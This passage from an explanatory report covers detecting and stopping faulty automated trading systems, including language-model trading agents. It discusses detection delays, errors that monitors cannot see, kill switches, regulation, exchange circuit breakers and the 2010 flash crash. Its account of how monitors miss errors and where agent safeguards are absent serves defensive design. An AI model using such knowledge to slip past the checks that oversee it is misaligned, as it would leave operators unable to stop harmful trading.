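The 14 seconds in the example start only when the first faulty markout arrives, so with ten-second markouts the alarm comes about 24 seconds after the fault begins. A firm losing £6,000 a second with a £120,000 margin would pass its limit after 20 seconds, about 4 seconds before the alarm.

The next table uses invented figures to compare the signals, again at one false alarm per million readings. The speeds assume that each reading brings new evidence, which is optimistic.

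| Signal | Change | Readings needed | Readings a second | Wait for outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from reference price | Mean moves by 0.3 pence, standard deviation 0.1 | 3–4 | 1 | None | 3–4 s |
| Pattern of outputs | Predicted rises go from 50% to 60% | 690 | 200 | None | 3.4 s |
| Markouts | Mean falls from +0.1 to −0.1 tick | 690 | 50 | 10 s | 24 s |
| Calibration | "60%" forecasts come true 55% of the time | 2,700 | 20 | 10 s | 2.4 min |

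A shorter markout can reduce both delays. The standard deviation of price moves grows roughly with the square root of time, so it might be about 0.32 tick for a one-second markout, compared with 1 tick for a ten-second one. Even if only half of the damage is visible after one second, that fall of 0.1 tick is about a third of a standard deviation. The test then needs about 280 fills, and the alarm comes after about 6.5 seconds instead of 24. But a fault in a model that predicts ten seconds ahead may not show up at all after one second, so it makes sense to measure both markouts.

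### When the normal level is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the firm knows exactly how healthy readings behave. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) reviews the theory for the case where the distributions before and after the change are both known, but in trading neither is known. Suppose the healthy mean is really 0.05 tick and the firm has set up its test for 0.1. By the closer approximation, the average number of fills between false alarms falls from 63 million to about 220,000. At 50 fills a second, false alarms would come every 75 minutes on average instead of every 41 trading days.

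Estimating a mean of 0.1 tick to within about 0.01 takes some 10,000 independent fills, and the market may change while the firm collects them. Statisticians have partial remedies. For example, *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) develops tests for cases in which the firm knows the family of the distribution under normal conditions but is missing one parameter, such as the scale.

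Markouts also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. On a volatile day, every market maker loses more to faster traders, and the mean markout could easily halve even if the model is working well. Where the exchange publishes its trades and quotes, the firm can help separate the two causes by calculating the average markout of all the waiting orders that filled and subtracting it from its own. If everyone's markouts have fallen, the model is probably not the cause. The firm may still want to widen its quotes because the losses are real, but returning to an older version of the model would not help, and stopping a working system also costs money.

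### When the readings are not independent

Pollak assumes independent observations, as do Gordon and Pollak, but markouts are not independent. At 50 fills a second, the markouts of 500 fills reflect much of the same ten-second price move. A rise in the price improves the markout of every purchase and worsens that of every sale. The effects cancel if the firm buys and sells equally, but during a trend most of its fills tend to be on one side.

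If any two markouts in the same ten-second block have a correlation of just 0.05, a test that assumes they are independent will raise a false alarm about once a minute instead of once in many days. To account for the correlation, the firm can average the markouts of the 500 fills in each block and run the CUSUM on the averages. These averages have a standard deviation of 0.23 tick, compared with 0.045 if the fills were independent. To limit false alarms to one per 2,000 blocks, or a million fills, the test needs about 20 blocks to detect the degradation, which raises the delay from 14 seconds to over three minutes. The true delay may be longer, because these figures assume that the blocks are independent of one another.

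A loss of accuracy takes longer to detect when each day's accuracy is correlated with the previous day's. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) estimates this delay for a model much slower than those used in high-speed trading. The model uses machine learning to rank up to 100 AI-related American shares by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. In daily market data from February 2016 to February 2025, the correlation was about 0.85, partly because consecutive 20-day periods overlap almost completely. Sanderink estimates that a particular loss of accuracy would take at least 60 trading days to detect if the days were independent, and 722 with the correlation. This twelvefold increase follows from the standard formula for this kind of dependence, (1 + 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85). Both figures exceed the 30 days Sanderink had allowed for detection, so the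 test failed either way.

### A model's own uncertainty is not enough

Many models output an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. A firm can average these estimates and raise an alarm when the average rises, without waiting for outcomes. Sanderink argues that this method cannot detect one important kind of drift, in which the inputs look the same as before but their relation to outcomes has changed.

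A fixed uncertainty model calculates its estimates from the inputs. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, so do the estimates and any average or other summary of them. Sanderink expresses this as a limit on accuracy. When good and bad periods are equally likely, a detector can tell them apart correctly at most (1 + δ) ÷ 2 of the time, where δ measures how far the distribution of the inputs has moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. If δ is 0.1, the best possible detector is right 55% of the time, and if δ is 0, it does no better than chance. The limit also applies to a CUSUM run on the estimates.

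The core of this result was already known from research on drift, as Sanderink acknowledges, but the tests on share data are useful. The daily average of the uncertainty estimates scored about 0.55 at identifying days on which the ranking was wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimates contained some information about which shares the model would rank badly on a given day, so a firm could still use them to reduce individual positions. An experiment with images shows the contrast more clearly, with the same kind of average scoring 0.955 when the images were visibly corrupted and exactly 0.5 when the images stayed the same and only the correct labels changed.

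The limit also applies to checks on the pattern of outputs and on disagreement between two fixed models, since both depend only on inputs. In Sanderink's data, a measure that combined changes in the inputs, the outputs and the correlations between shares scored 0.64 at predicting a slump in accuracy ten days ahead, and disagreement between two models scored 0.50. These checks can still catch a mapping error or a corrupted calculation, because such faults change the model's output for the same market. To detect a change in the market's own behaviour, the firm may have to rely on outcomes, using calibration and markouts.

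Sanderink's solution was to compare the ranking with returns after 5 days instead of 20 and run a CUSUM on the result. This test scored 0.80 at identifying breakdowns in accuracy, against 0.71 for one that waited the full 20 days. During development, it detected 10 of the 21 breakdowns that came without an earlier change in the inputs, still fewer than half, while the 20-day test detected 5. When both detected a breakdown, the 5-day test typically did so 25 trading days earlier. In fast trading, one-second markouts use early outcomes in the same way.

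A live trial in spring 2026, with only four weekly predictions, shows how waiting for outcomes delays the response. President Trump announced broad tariffs on 2 April. The model's ranking for the week of 6 April was badly wrong, but its health score, which depended mainly on past outcomes, was still above the warning level on 6 April. By 13 April the score had fallen below that level, and the system cut its positions to about 15% of their normal size. A check on the inputs had already raised a strong drift warning on 13 March, nearly three weeks before the tariff announcement.

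Sanderink worked alone, on one group of shares chosen partly with hindsight, and the main results come from simulated trading. Acting on the health score also lowered the simulated Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the volatility of returns, from 2.73 to 1.93. It fell because the strategy often made money on days when its overall ranking of the shares was poor. Acting on an accurate warning about a model can therefore still cost the firm money.

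Live evidence is scarce outside trading too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources from many fields. Of the 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production. A firm that buys a drift detector should test it on the firm's own past faults before relying on the advertised performance.

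### Errors that no monitor can see

More readings cannot help if the readings don't depend on the error. Suppose a firm monitors the total number and value of its orders, and a fault moves purchases from one stock to another at the same price. Both totals stay the same, so D is zero and the expected delay in detecting the fault is infinite. Checking more often or adding a more accurate monitor of the same totals makes no difference. The firm needs a monitor that counts orders for each stock.

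Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this, sorting errors by their effect on the monitors as a group. Some errors change what the agent tries to do in a way that a monitor reads directly, so the evidence is there at the first check. Others show up only through their later effects. For example, if a program undervalues the shares it holds, the monitors may not read that value, but the program keeps selling and its position gradually changes. The signal starts near zero and grows, so detection takes longer. The remaining errors never affect any reading. The proof assumes that an error shifts the average reading without changing the amount of noise. If an error also makes the readings more variable, a test of their variance may detect it.

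A good control can hide an error from the monitors, as the hedging program did in the mispricing example by keeping the firm's position near zero. An order gate can do the same, because the trades that get past it look normal even if the model sends it thousands of bad orders. Nagaraj and Lee recommend monitoring what the agent attempts before any control acts on it. For a trading firm, this means recording the model's quotes and orders before they reach the gate, and running the tests on those as well as on the fills.

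Noise that monitors share is less of a problem, because it slows detection without preventing it. With the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, adding monitors can cut the delay for the 0.2-tick fault from 690 readings to 345 at best. With a correlation of 0.1, the minimum would be 69. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, this limit applies only to errors that look like the shared noise. If all the monitors use one price feed, for instance, a fault that resembles an error in that feed stays hard to detect, but a fault that affects the monitors differently becomes easier to detect with each monitor added.

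## Stopping the system and deciding who may stop it

An alarm saves no money until a person or program changes what the firm sends to the market. The change can range from slightly widening a quote to withdrawing the whole firm from every market. A small change costs little if the alarm is false, so a program can make it at once. Stopping all trading can itself cause losses, so the firm has to decide in advance when a program may do this and which people may.

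### From an alert to a full stop

| Response | What it limits | Cost if the alarm is false | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Nothing until a person acts | Staff attention | Yes |
| Slow down | The size or number of new orders | Some missed trades | Yes |
| Widen quotes | Losses from small pricing errors | Fewer fills | Yes |
| Withdraw quotes | All losses from quoting | All quoting income until the quotes return | Yes |
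| Cancel orders and block new ones | Everything that has not yet traded | Quoting income and unfinished hedges | Yes, on preset triggers |
| Reduce the position | Losses on what the firm already holds | Trading costs it cannot recover | Usually not |

Most of these responses only limit what the firm does next. If the alarm was false, the firm can put its quotes back within seconds and has lost only the trades it missed. But reducing the position means sending new orders, and the firm can't undo them once they are filled. It also relies on the firm's position record and prices, either of which may be the source of the error. If a lost update leaves 10,000 shares on the record that the firm has already sold, a program that sells them again creates a short position of 10,000 shares. A person should normally check the position against an outside record before the firm trades out of it.

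The response should be as broad as the fault. A stale price in one share is a reason to withdraw that share's quotes, and a wrongly mapped index future is a reason to withdraw every quote that depends on it. If the firm is losing money and nobody can tell where the losses are coming from, it should stop everything.

### Kill switches at the firm, the broker and the exchange

A kill switch should block new orders before it cancels the waiting ones. In the mispricing example, if the switch only cancels orders, the quoting program replaces the 200 underpriced offers and the firm keeps losing £6,000 a second. If the switch blocks new orders first, each remaining offer can fill only once, which limits the further loss to about £6,000 in total as long as prices don't change.

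The firm's own message limit can delay the cancellations. Cancelling two quotes in each of 200 stocks takes 400 messages, which need four seconds to pass through a gateway that allows 100 messages a second. The firm can exempt cancellations from the limit, or send one mass-cancel instruction where the exchange accepts it.

Article 12 of the European Commission's standards for algorithmic trading requires a firm to have "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including its clients' orders, on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Without this information, it could not stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running. Article 12 covers only cancellation, so a firm also needs to be able to shut an algorithm down, which Article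 14 requires separately.

A firm may combine several switches and procedures to suit its systems, according to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer to a question about Article 12. However, the firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, immediately through a single decision. A firm with five trading systems and five switches therefore needs somebody with authority over all five.

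A switch inside the firm can fail along with the firm's other systems, so the broker and the exchange may have their own switches. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, recommends that brokers have a switch that disables trading on their platform and cancels all waiting orders. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012) adds that the exchange can provide this function. In the EU, a broker whose clients trade under its exchange membership must be able to stop their orders. The broker's switch is cruder than the firm's because the broker may not know which of the client's strategies sent an order. It also can't stop orders the client sends through another broker.

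An exchange's switch works only on that exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three cases: when the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the exchange or the regulator has suspended trading. A firm that trades on ten exchanges should have ten emergency contacts ready, along with whatever each exchange needs to confirm the caller's identity.

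With cancel on disconnect, the exchange removes a firm's waiting orders when the firm's connection drops. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) lists this among the pre-trade controls, along with limits on order size and position. Cancel on disconnect protects a firm that has lost contact with its quotes, but it rarely helps with a silent error, because the connection stays up. Even a frozen trading program may go unnoticed if a separate program keeps sending heartbeat messages.

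Staff can also disconnect the firm on purpose as a crude kill switch. They need to know beforehand whether cancel on disconnect is active, because if it isn't, the orders stay in the book and the firm has cut off its own means of cancelling them. But when it is active, a half-second network fault can remove hundreds of good quotes, which then return at the back of the queue, and can cancel a hedge that the firm still needed.

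### How a stop can cause losses

In the mispricing example, the firm sells about £10 million of shares a second. If each hedge follows half a second after the sale, a switch that blocks every new order leaves the firm short by about £5 million. A 1% rise in the market would then cost it £50,000, as much as the original fault costs in eight seconds.

One remedy is a reduce-only mode, in which the gateway accepts only orders that bring the position closer to zero. The gateway must take the position from an independent source, such as the drop copy. If it uses a faulty internal record, it may let through orders that make the position larger and block orders that would shrink it.

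Cancellations can also arrive too late. If another trader fills the firm's buy order 20 microseconds before the cancellation reaches the exchange, the firm owns the shares. A program that counts every cancellation as successful will then show the wrong position, and staff may hedge the wrong amount. The firm should treat an order as live until the exchange confirms it is gone.

Stopping the system also withdraws orders that other traders were relying on. Suppose there are buy orders for 50,000 shares at the best bid, and the firm's orders account for 20,000 of them. A market order to sell 40,000 shares would have filled entirely at that price, but after the firm withdraws, a quarter of it has to trade at lower prices. If other firms' programs withdraw when prices move sharply, the fall can make them withdraw too.

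The EU standards require firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and ESMA mentions gradual procedures for this purpose. A gradual withdrawal makes sense if the quotes are still correct, for example when the firm is stopping because a backup system has failed. If the prices are wrong, leaving them in the market longer helps only the traders who exploit them.

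The firm may also be stuck with a position while the market moves against it. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the value of a £10 million holding has a standard deviation of about £42,000 over a 40-minute stop. Selling the holding at once costs at least £4,000, half the spread in the earlier example, and more if the sale pushes the price down. Selling a small holding in a heavily traded share may well be cheaper than keeping it through the stop, but selling one as large as Knight Capital's can be ruinous.

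Wang and Saxena compared two rules for limiting losses in their simulated market of language-model agents. Both rules ran outside the model and took effect once an agent had lost 3% of a full position. One stopped the agent from trading, and the other sold its holding. The selling rule caused the share price to fall by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

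Freezing also worked better when the bad news was true. After a real 8% fall in the share's value, 400 agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their investors ended four to six percentage points behind those who held their shares. With trading halts and loss limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

These results favour freezing when many agents hold the same share and follow the same rule. They are weaker guidance for a single firm. The simulation includes traders who always buy when the share is priced below its true value, which rewards waiting, and a real firm may have borrowed money against a position it can't afford to keep.

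### How many false stops are worth accepting

Suppose a fault costs a firm $50,000 a minute and a person takes four minutes to stop it after the alarm. Each fault then costs $200,000 in reaction delay. If a fault occurs once in 100 trading days, a stop that acts at the moment of the alarm saves an average of $2,000 a day. But the same alarm sometimes goes off when nothing is wrong. If each false stop costs $20,000, the automatic stop pays only if there is less than one false stop every ten days. In general, it pays when:

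false stops per day × cost of each < faults per day × loss per minute × minutes saved

An automatic stop is worth less when staff react faster. If staff could reliably react within one minute, the automatic stop would save only $500 a day, and the firm could accept only one false stop every 40 days.

The cost of a false stop depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose the $20,000 is 40 minutes of missed trading at $500 a minute. If staff can confirm that nothing is wrong and restart the program within four minutes, the false stop costs at most $2,000, and the automatic stop saves money overall with up to one false stop a day. So it often makes sense for the program to stop first and a person to investigate afterwards. A quick restart helps less when most of the cost comes from half-finished hedges, because the firm incurs that cost however short the stop is.

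A firm can act on weaker evidence when the response is milder. If widening the quotes prevents half the loss and costs $500 when the alarm is false, it pays at up to two false alarms a day, 20 times the limit for a full stop. In the CUSUM test described earlier, allowing 20 times as many false alarms lowers the threshold by log(20), or about 3, so the test needs 150 fewer fills to detect the 0.2-tick fault. At 50 fills a second, the firm can widen its quotes three seconds before it has enough evidence to stop. But wider quotes produce fewer and better fills, so the firm should keep testing the model's original prices as well.

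The frequency of faults is the least certain number in the calculation. A firm that has had three faults in 300 days would estimate one per 100 days, but with so few faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 34 days to one in 480. The acceptable rate of false stops would then range from one in three days to one in 48. Averages also understate the danger of a fault that could bankrupt the firm, because a bankrupt firm doesn't get the later days over which the savings would average out. A firm facing that danger should accept more false stops than the formula allows.

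In some systems, false stops cost more than the faults. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers*, a short guide to automatic shut-offs for AI systems in general, lists this among their limitations and adds that the monitoring software can itself make a system unstable. A firm that has never added up the cost of its false stops can't know whether they cost more than its faults.

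### What people add, and why they react late

People can use information that the monitors don't have. A monitor may show only that the firm is losing $50,000 a minute, while a trader knows that the exchange has just announced a fault or that every market maker is losing money on the same news. A person can also telephone the exchange, limit a stop to one strategy and decide what to do with an unplanned position. A firm can't set a threshold for each of these situations in advance.

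One reason not to rely on people to stop the system is that they react slowly, and false alarms make them slower. At the break-even rate in the example, there are ten false alarms for every real one. The automatic stop is still worth having, because stopping one real fault saves enough to cover the cost of ten false stops. But a person who has seen ten false alarms will probably expect the next to be false too, an effect called alert fatigue. If it leads staff to overlook one real alarm in four, and an overlooked fault runs for 30 minutes, the average reaction time rises from 4 minutes to 10.5 and the average loss from $200,000 to $525,000.

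Those figures are invented, and good measurements of alert fatigue on trading desks are scarce. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people operating a system. A Citigroup trader dismissed a list of 711 warnings without scrolling through it, although that was a response to one long list rather than a gradual loss of attention. Firms can reduce the burden by combining alerts with the same cause, ranking them by the money at risk and sending people only those that need a decision.

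Unclear authority causes further delay, as it did at Knight Capital, which had no procedure for disconnecting its router. Incentives can also favour waiting. If ten alarms in 11 are false, a trader who stops the system every time will usually be wrong, and each false stop has a visible cost of $20,000. A firm can counter both problems by naming the people who may stop trading without asking anyone, and by not penalising them for false stops made in good faith.

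The EU standards let the firm choose who may use the kill switch, but require it to have a policy on when to use it. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the switch or be able to reach somebody who does. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders. The firm must also test its emergency contact procedures from time to time, including outside trading hours, which would show whether the person with authority to use the switch can be reached.

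Only some systems can safely wait for a person. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose report has authors from AI companies, universities and civil society groups, bases the need for real-time detection on three criteria. Stakes are the harm a failure could do, and reversibility is how easily somebody could undo the action. Affordances are the agent's reach, meaning the tools it can choose, the memory it keeps between sessions and how far it can plan on its own.

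The report is about general-purpose agents, such as those that book flights, and gives no thresholds. It classes all financial transactions as irreversible, so trading systems differ from one another mostly in stakes and reach. If a news model can move a quote by at most 0.1 pence, and a cap limits the total the firm can trade on it, an alert to a person may be enough. An agent that picks its own tools and can trade the whole account needs a stop that works without anyone's approval.

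### Stopping agents built from language models

Unlike a simple threshold, a language model can read the news and the logs before deciding whether to stop the system, but it is slow, and the fault may have affected it too. In their 2026 survey of trading agents, Xia and colleagues propose dividing the work between two layers. A "gating layer" of fast, deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input, would stop the system within a fraction of a millisecond. Language models in a separate "explanation layer" would then work out what caused the stop.

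An explanation that arrives a minute later may still shorten the search for the fault. It may also be fluent and wrong, so Xia and colleagues want every claim in it tied to logs that nobody can alter. They also ask developers to publish how long each automatic trigger takes and how often it goes off falsely. A firm needs both numbers for the calculation above. This is a design proposal that the survey does not test. The survey also notes that the literature often mentions kill switches and similar safeguards but rarely describes them in enough detail to reproduce.

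Wang and Saxena looked for such safeguards in 15 academic trading agents, chosen from 127 candidate papers. None of the 15 papers describes automated anomaly detection or a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model. Wang and Saxena gave three of them partial credit for reacting quickly to a shock. One of the three describes TradingAgents, a popular open-source design whose agents act as analysts, traders and risk managers. Its risk team can overrule a trade, but only by exchanging messages and debating with the other agents.

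The researchers ran TradingAgents five times from start to finish, using the smallest model it supports and the shortest reasoning. The median decision took more than 240 seconds. If such a system had to decide whether to stop itself, it would be no faster than the person in the example above, and the fault would cost the same $200,000.

All 15 are research systems, and the ratings cover what the papers describe, so a working version might include a control that its paper omits. Wang and Saxena therefore also examined the code of the seven systems that have released it. None of the seven enforces a loss or position limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the only stop-loss is a number that the model writes in its report. QuantAgent's released code contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that its paper describes. None of the seven can send an order to a broker, so the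 missing limits do no harm until somebody connects one of these systems to a real account and assumes that the safeguards are there.

In the simulated market, a simple halt was very effective. It froze new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell within a minute by more than three times its normal one-minute standard deviation. With 400 agents, this cut the average fall after a fake headline from 9.6% to 1.1%. In a crash that began elsewhere, agents based on DeepSeek's model deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%; with the halt, the fall was again 9.2%. When the same agents decided every minute instead of every four, they deepened the crash to 35.9% because they sold into the fall sooner.

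The halt also went off when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, the agents based on Google's Gemini set it off 2.4 times on average through their own trading, so they were frozen for up to 24 minutes. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced this only to 1.5 times. For the DeepSeek agents, the same change reduced the rate from 0.6 to 0.2. An investor who trades a few times a week could tolerate any of these rates, but a market maker could not, because it earns its money by being in the market all day.

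### Conditions for restarting

Some restarts can be automatic. A program that withdrew its quotes because the data were more than 50 milliseconds old can restore them once the data are fresh. To avoid switching on and off repeatedly, it should wait until the data are well within that limit, such as less than 5 milliseconds old for a full second. It should also count its restarts, since a feed that fails three times in an hour needs a person's attention.

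After an unexplained loss, a person should decide whether to restart the system. The EU standards already require this for a strategy that has exceeded its limit on repeated executions, and Xia and colleagues recommend a manual review after any automatic halt, partly to avoid decisions made under stress. A sensible rule lets one person stop the system but requires two to agree to restart it, at least one of them from outside the trading desk, because the desk loses income while the system is stopped.

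Before they agree, they should have answers to a short list of questions:

- Has every exchange confirmed that the old orders are gone?
- Does the position match the clearing member's record?
- What caused the fault, and has the firm removed it or isolated the part that failed?
- Which version of the model and code is on each server?
- Would the alarm go off again if the same fault returned?

Staff should save the model's state, memory and recent inputs before changing anything, because a restart can erase the evidence. They should also make repairs while the system is stopped. Knight Capital tried to repair a live router and made the fault worse.

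Wang and Saxena add a useful test for agents that learn from experience, replaying the day with clean data and comparing the decisions. If the decisions change, the corrupted data influenced them. An agent that stored a false headline in its memory could keep trading on it after the feed had recovered, so they recommend isolating doubtful memories until somebody has checked them. None of the 15 systems they reviewed has a recovery routine that a crash would trigger.

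When the firm resumes trading, it should send smaller orders rather than fewer. The CUSUM test needs about 690 fills to detect a 0.2-tick fault, whatever the size of each fill. At 50 fills a second and a tenth of the normal order size, those fills arrive in 14 seconds, and an undetected fault costs a tenth as much as it would at normal size. With full-sized orders at 5 fills a second, they take more than two minutes to arrive, and the firm loses as much before the alarm as it would have at full speed.

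## Circuit breakers run by exchanges and regulators

Exchanges and regulators run their own circuit breakers, which may still stop the trading if a firm's controls fail. These automatically pause or restrict trading in a share when its price moves too far, whatever the cause. They apply to everyone who trades the share, and no firm can switch them off. But they allow far larger errors than a firm's own limits do, so a faulty program can lose more than its firm can bear before one takes effect.

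### Price bands on single shares

The American price bands described earlier are part of a scheme called limit up/limit down (LULD). They extend a set percentage above and below the reference price, which is the share's average price over the past five minutes. For companies in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 and the more heavily traded funds, the percentage is 5% if the share closed above $3 the day before. For most other shares above $3, it is 10%. The 5% band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

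No trade may take place outside the band. If the best offer falls to the lower edge, or the best bid rises to the upper edge, a 15-second "limit state" begins. If traders fill or cancel those orders within the 15 seconds, trading returns to normal. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes and may add another five, according to the LULD Plan.

Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses during the year, or one pause for every nine limit states. The pauses averaged about 43 a day across the market, and about two-thirds were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. The thousand or so largest companies together had fewer than one a day. A firm that trades mainly large companies' shares can't expect a band to stop its errors often,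 because it takes heavy selling to move such a share by 5% in a few minutes.

### How far a faulty program can go inside the band

Suppose a large company's stock trades at $50 and a faulty program starts selling it. The lower band is $47.50. If the price falls by 50 cents a second, it reaches the band in five seconds. The 15-second limit state follows, during which buyers can still trade at $47.50. If the program keeps offering shares, the pause starts about 20 seconds after the fault. At 10,000 shares a second, the program can sell 50,000 shares for about $2.4 million on the way down, and up to 150,000 more at the band if there are enough buyers. The total could be nearly $10 million in one company's stock, about twice the $5 million exposure cap in the earlier example.

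When trading resumes after the pause, new bands form around the new price, and the faulty program can push the share down by another 5% unless somebody has stopped it in the meantime.

A slower error may never reach the band, because the reference price follows the share price down. If the price falls by 1% a minute and trades are spread evenly over time, the price stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The published reference price lags a little further, since it changes only when the new value would differ by at least 1%, but the share price still stays less than 5% below it. After half an hour the share has lost 26% of its value without entering a limit state. By the same arithmetic, a steady fall has to be faster than roughly 1.5% a minute to reach a 5% band.

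In 2012, before these bands came into force, a fault at Knight Capital moved some share prices by more than 10% in 45 minutes. Spread evenly, a 10% move over that time is about 0.2% a minute. The actual moves were less even, but today's bands would probably have missed many of them.

The protection will be weaker at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) creates price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which the exchanges expect to introduce on 6 December 2026. The bands extend 20% on each side and stay fixed all night. They are based on two prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., to allow for news released after the close. If both are $50, the share can trade between $40 and $60. Reaching a band does not trigger an automatic pause. The listing exchange can halt trading for the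 rest of the night, but a person has to make that decision, and until then a faulty program can keep selling at $40.

### Market-wide halts, auctions and futures limits

A second American mechanism halts trading in all shares and share options at once. It takes effect when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that the first two levels can each halt trading only once a day. After a 7% halt, a further fall doesn't cause another until the index is down 13%.

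During the 15-minute halt, NYSE still accepts cancellations, and it accepts new orders for the auction that reopens each stock it lists. A firm that discovers a fault can therefore withdraw its orders before trading resumes, but a faulty program that nobody has stopped can fill the auction with bad orders.

European exchanges usually respond to a sharp move with an auction. EU law requires them to be able to halt or restrict trading after a significant price move, but leaves them to set the thresholds, which differ between exchanges and shares. The exchange typically compares the price of the next possible trade with the last trade and with the last auction price. If the next price is too far from either, the exchange blocks the trade without a 15-second wait, collects orders for a few minutes and then executes them at a single price. On the London Stock Exchange, the auction lasts five minutes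 plus a random extra period of up to 30 seconds, which makes a last-moment manipulative order harder to time. An auction on one European exchange doesn't automatically stop trading in the same share on another.

Futures exchanges set their own price limits. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the main futures on American share indices trade, doesn't allow those futures to trade more than 7% away from their reference price overnight. It also applies a narrower 3.5% limit that moves with the price.

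| Mechanism | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US band, large companies | 5% from the five-minute average price | 15 seconds at the limit, then a 5-minute pause |
| US band, most other shares above $3 | 10% from the same average | The same |
| US market-wide, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
| US market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% at any time | Rest of the day |
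| London auction | Varies by share | About 5 minutes |
| CME share-index futures, overnight | 7% | No trades beyond the limit |
| South Korea, level 1 | Index down 8% for one minute | 20 minutes |

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Most of the American rules date from the aftermath of the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Share prices were already falling because of the Greek debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (CME futures on the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion.

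The program used an ordinary execution algorithm, not machine learning. It was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it sold about 900 in the next. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The algorithm followed its instructions exactly, so a monitor that compared its orders with those instructions would have found nothing wrong.

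Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-mini fell by more than 5%. In the last 14 seconds of that fall, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. Waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic CME safeguard called stop logic paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after detecting that the next trades would set off a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. During the pause some of the selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover, although the algorithm kept selling for about another six minutes.

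A single event can't show what would have happened without the five-second pause. After a 5% fall in under five minutes, bargain-hunters might have arrived anyway. The pause does show that a halt need not be long enough for people to think, because five seconds gave trading programs time to update their prices and place new orders.

The pause protected only the futures. Many automated traders had withdrawn from individual shares because the price moves had triggered their own risk limits. Sell orders were then filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to trade. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. LULD bands now block such trades.

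In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) cites this as evidence that automated systems can each work as designed yet together destabilise the market. A firm that compared its program's behaviour with the previous day's would have had no reason to intervene.

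This explanation is incomplete. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel. The CFTC said these orders contributed to the imbalance that day. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders mattered is still disputed.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which fell about 9%. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and switched to the S&P 500. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020) describes that index as a better basis for coordinating halts between shares and futures.

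### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A halt could help by giving buyers time. When prices fall fast, buyers can't be sure what price they will get, and may stay away for that reason. A pause followed by an auction reduces this uncertainty. According to a review from the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, theoretical models in which traders have different information tend to support circuit breakers.

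The main objection is that traders who expect a halt will try to sell before it starts, and so bring it on. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) sets out a model in which optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to hold more shares. Nobody can sell during a halt, so carrying the debt through one is too risky, and the optimists have to sell shares to repay it as the halt approaches. The price then depends increasingly on the pessimists' valuation. It falls further and swings more widely than it would without the breaker, and the swings make it more likely to reach the threshold.

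The effect is strongest when the pessimists own only a small part of the wealth, because the ordinary price then mostly reflects the optimists' view and has further to fall. The model leaves out faulty programs and the confusion of a real crash, so it shows that halts can do harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit.

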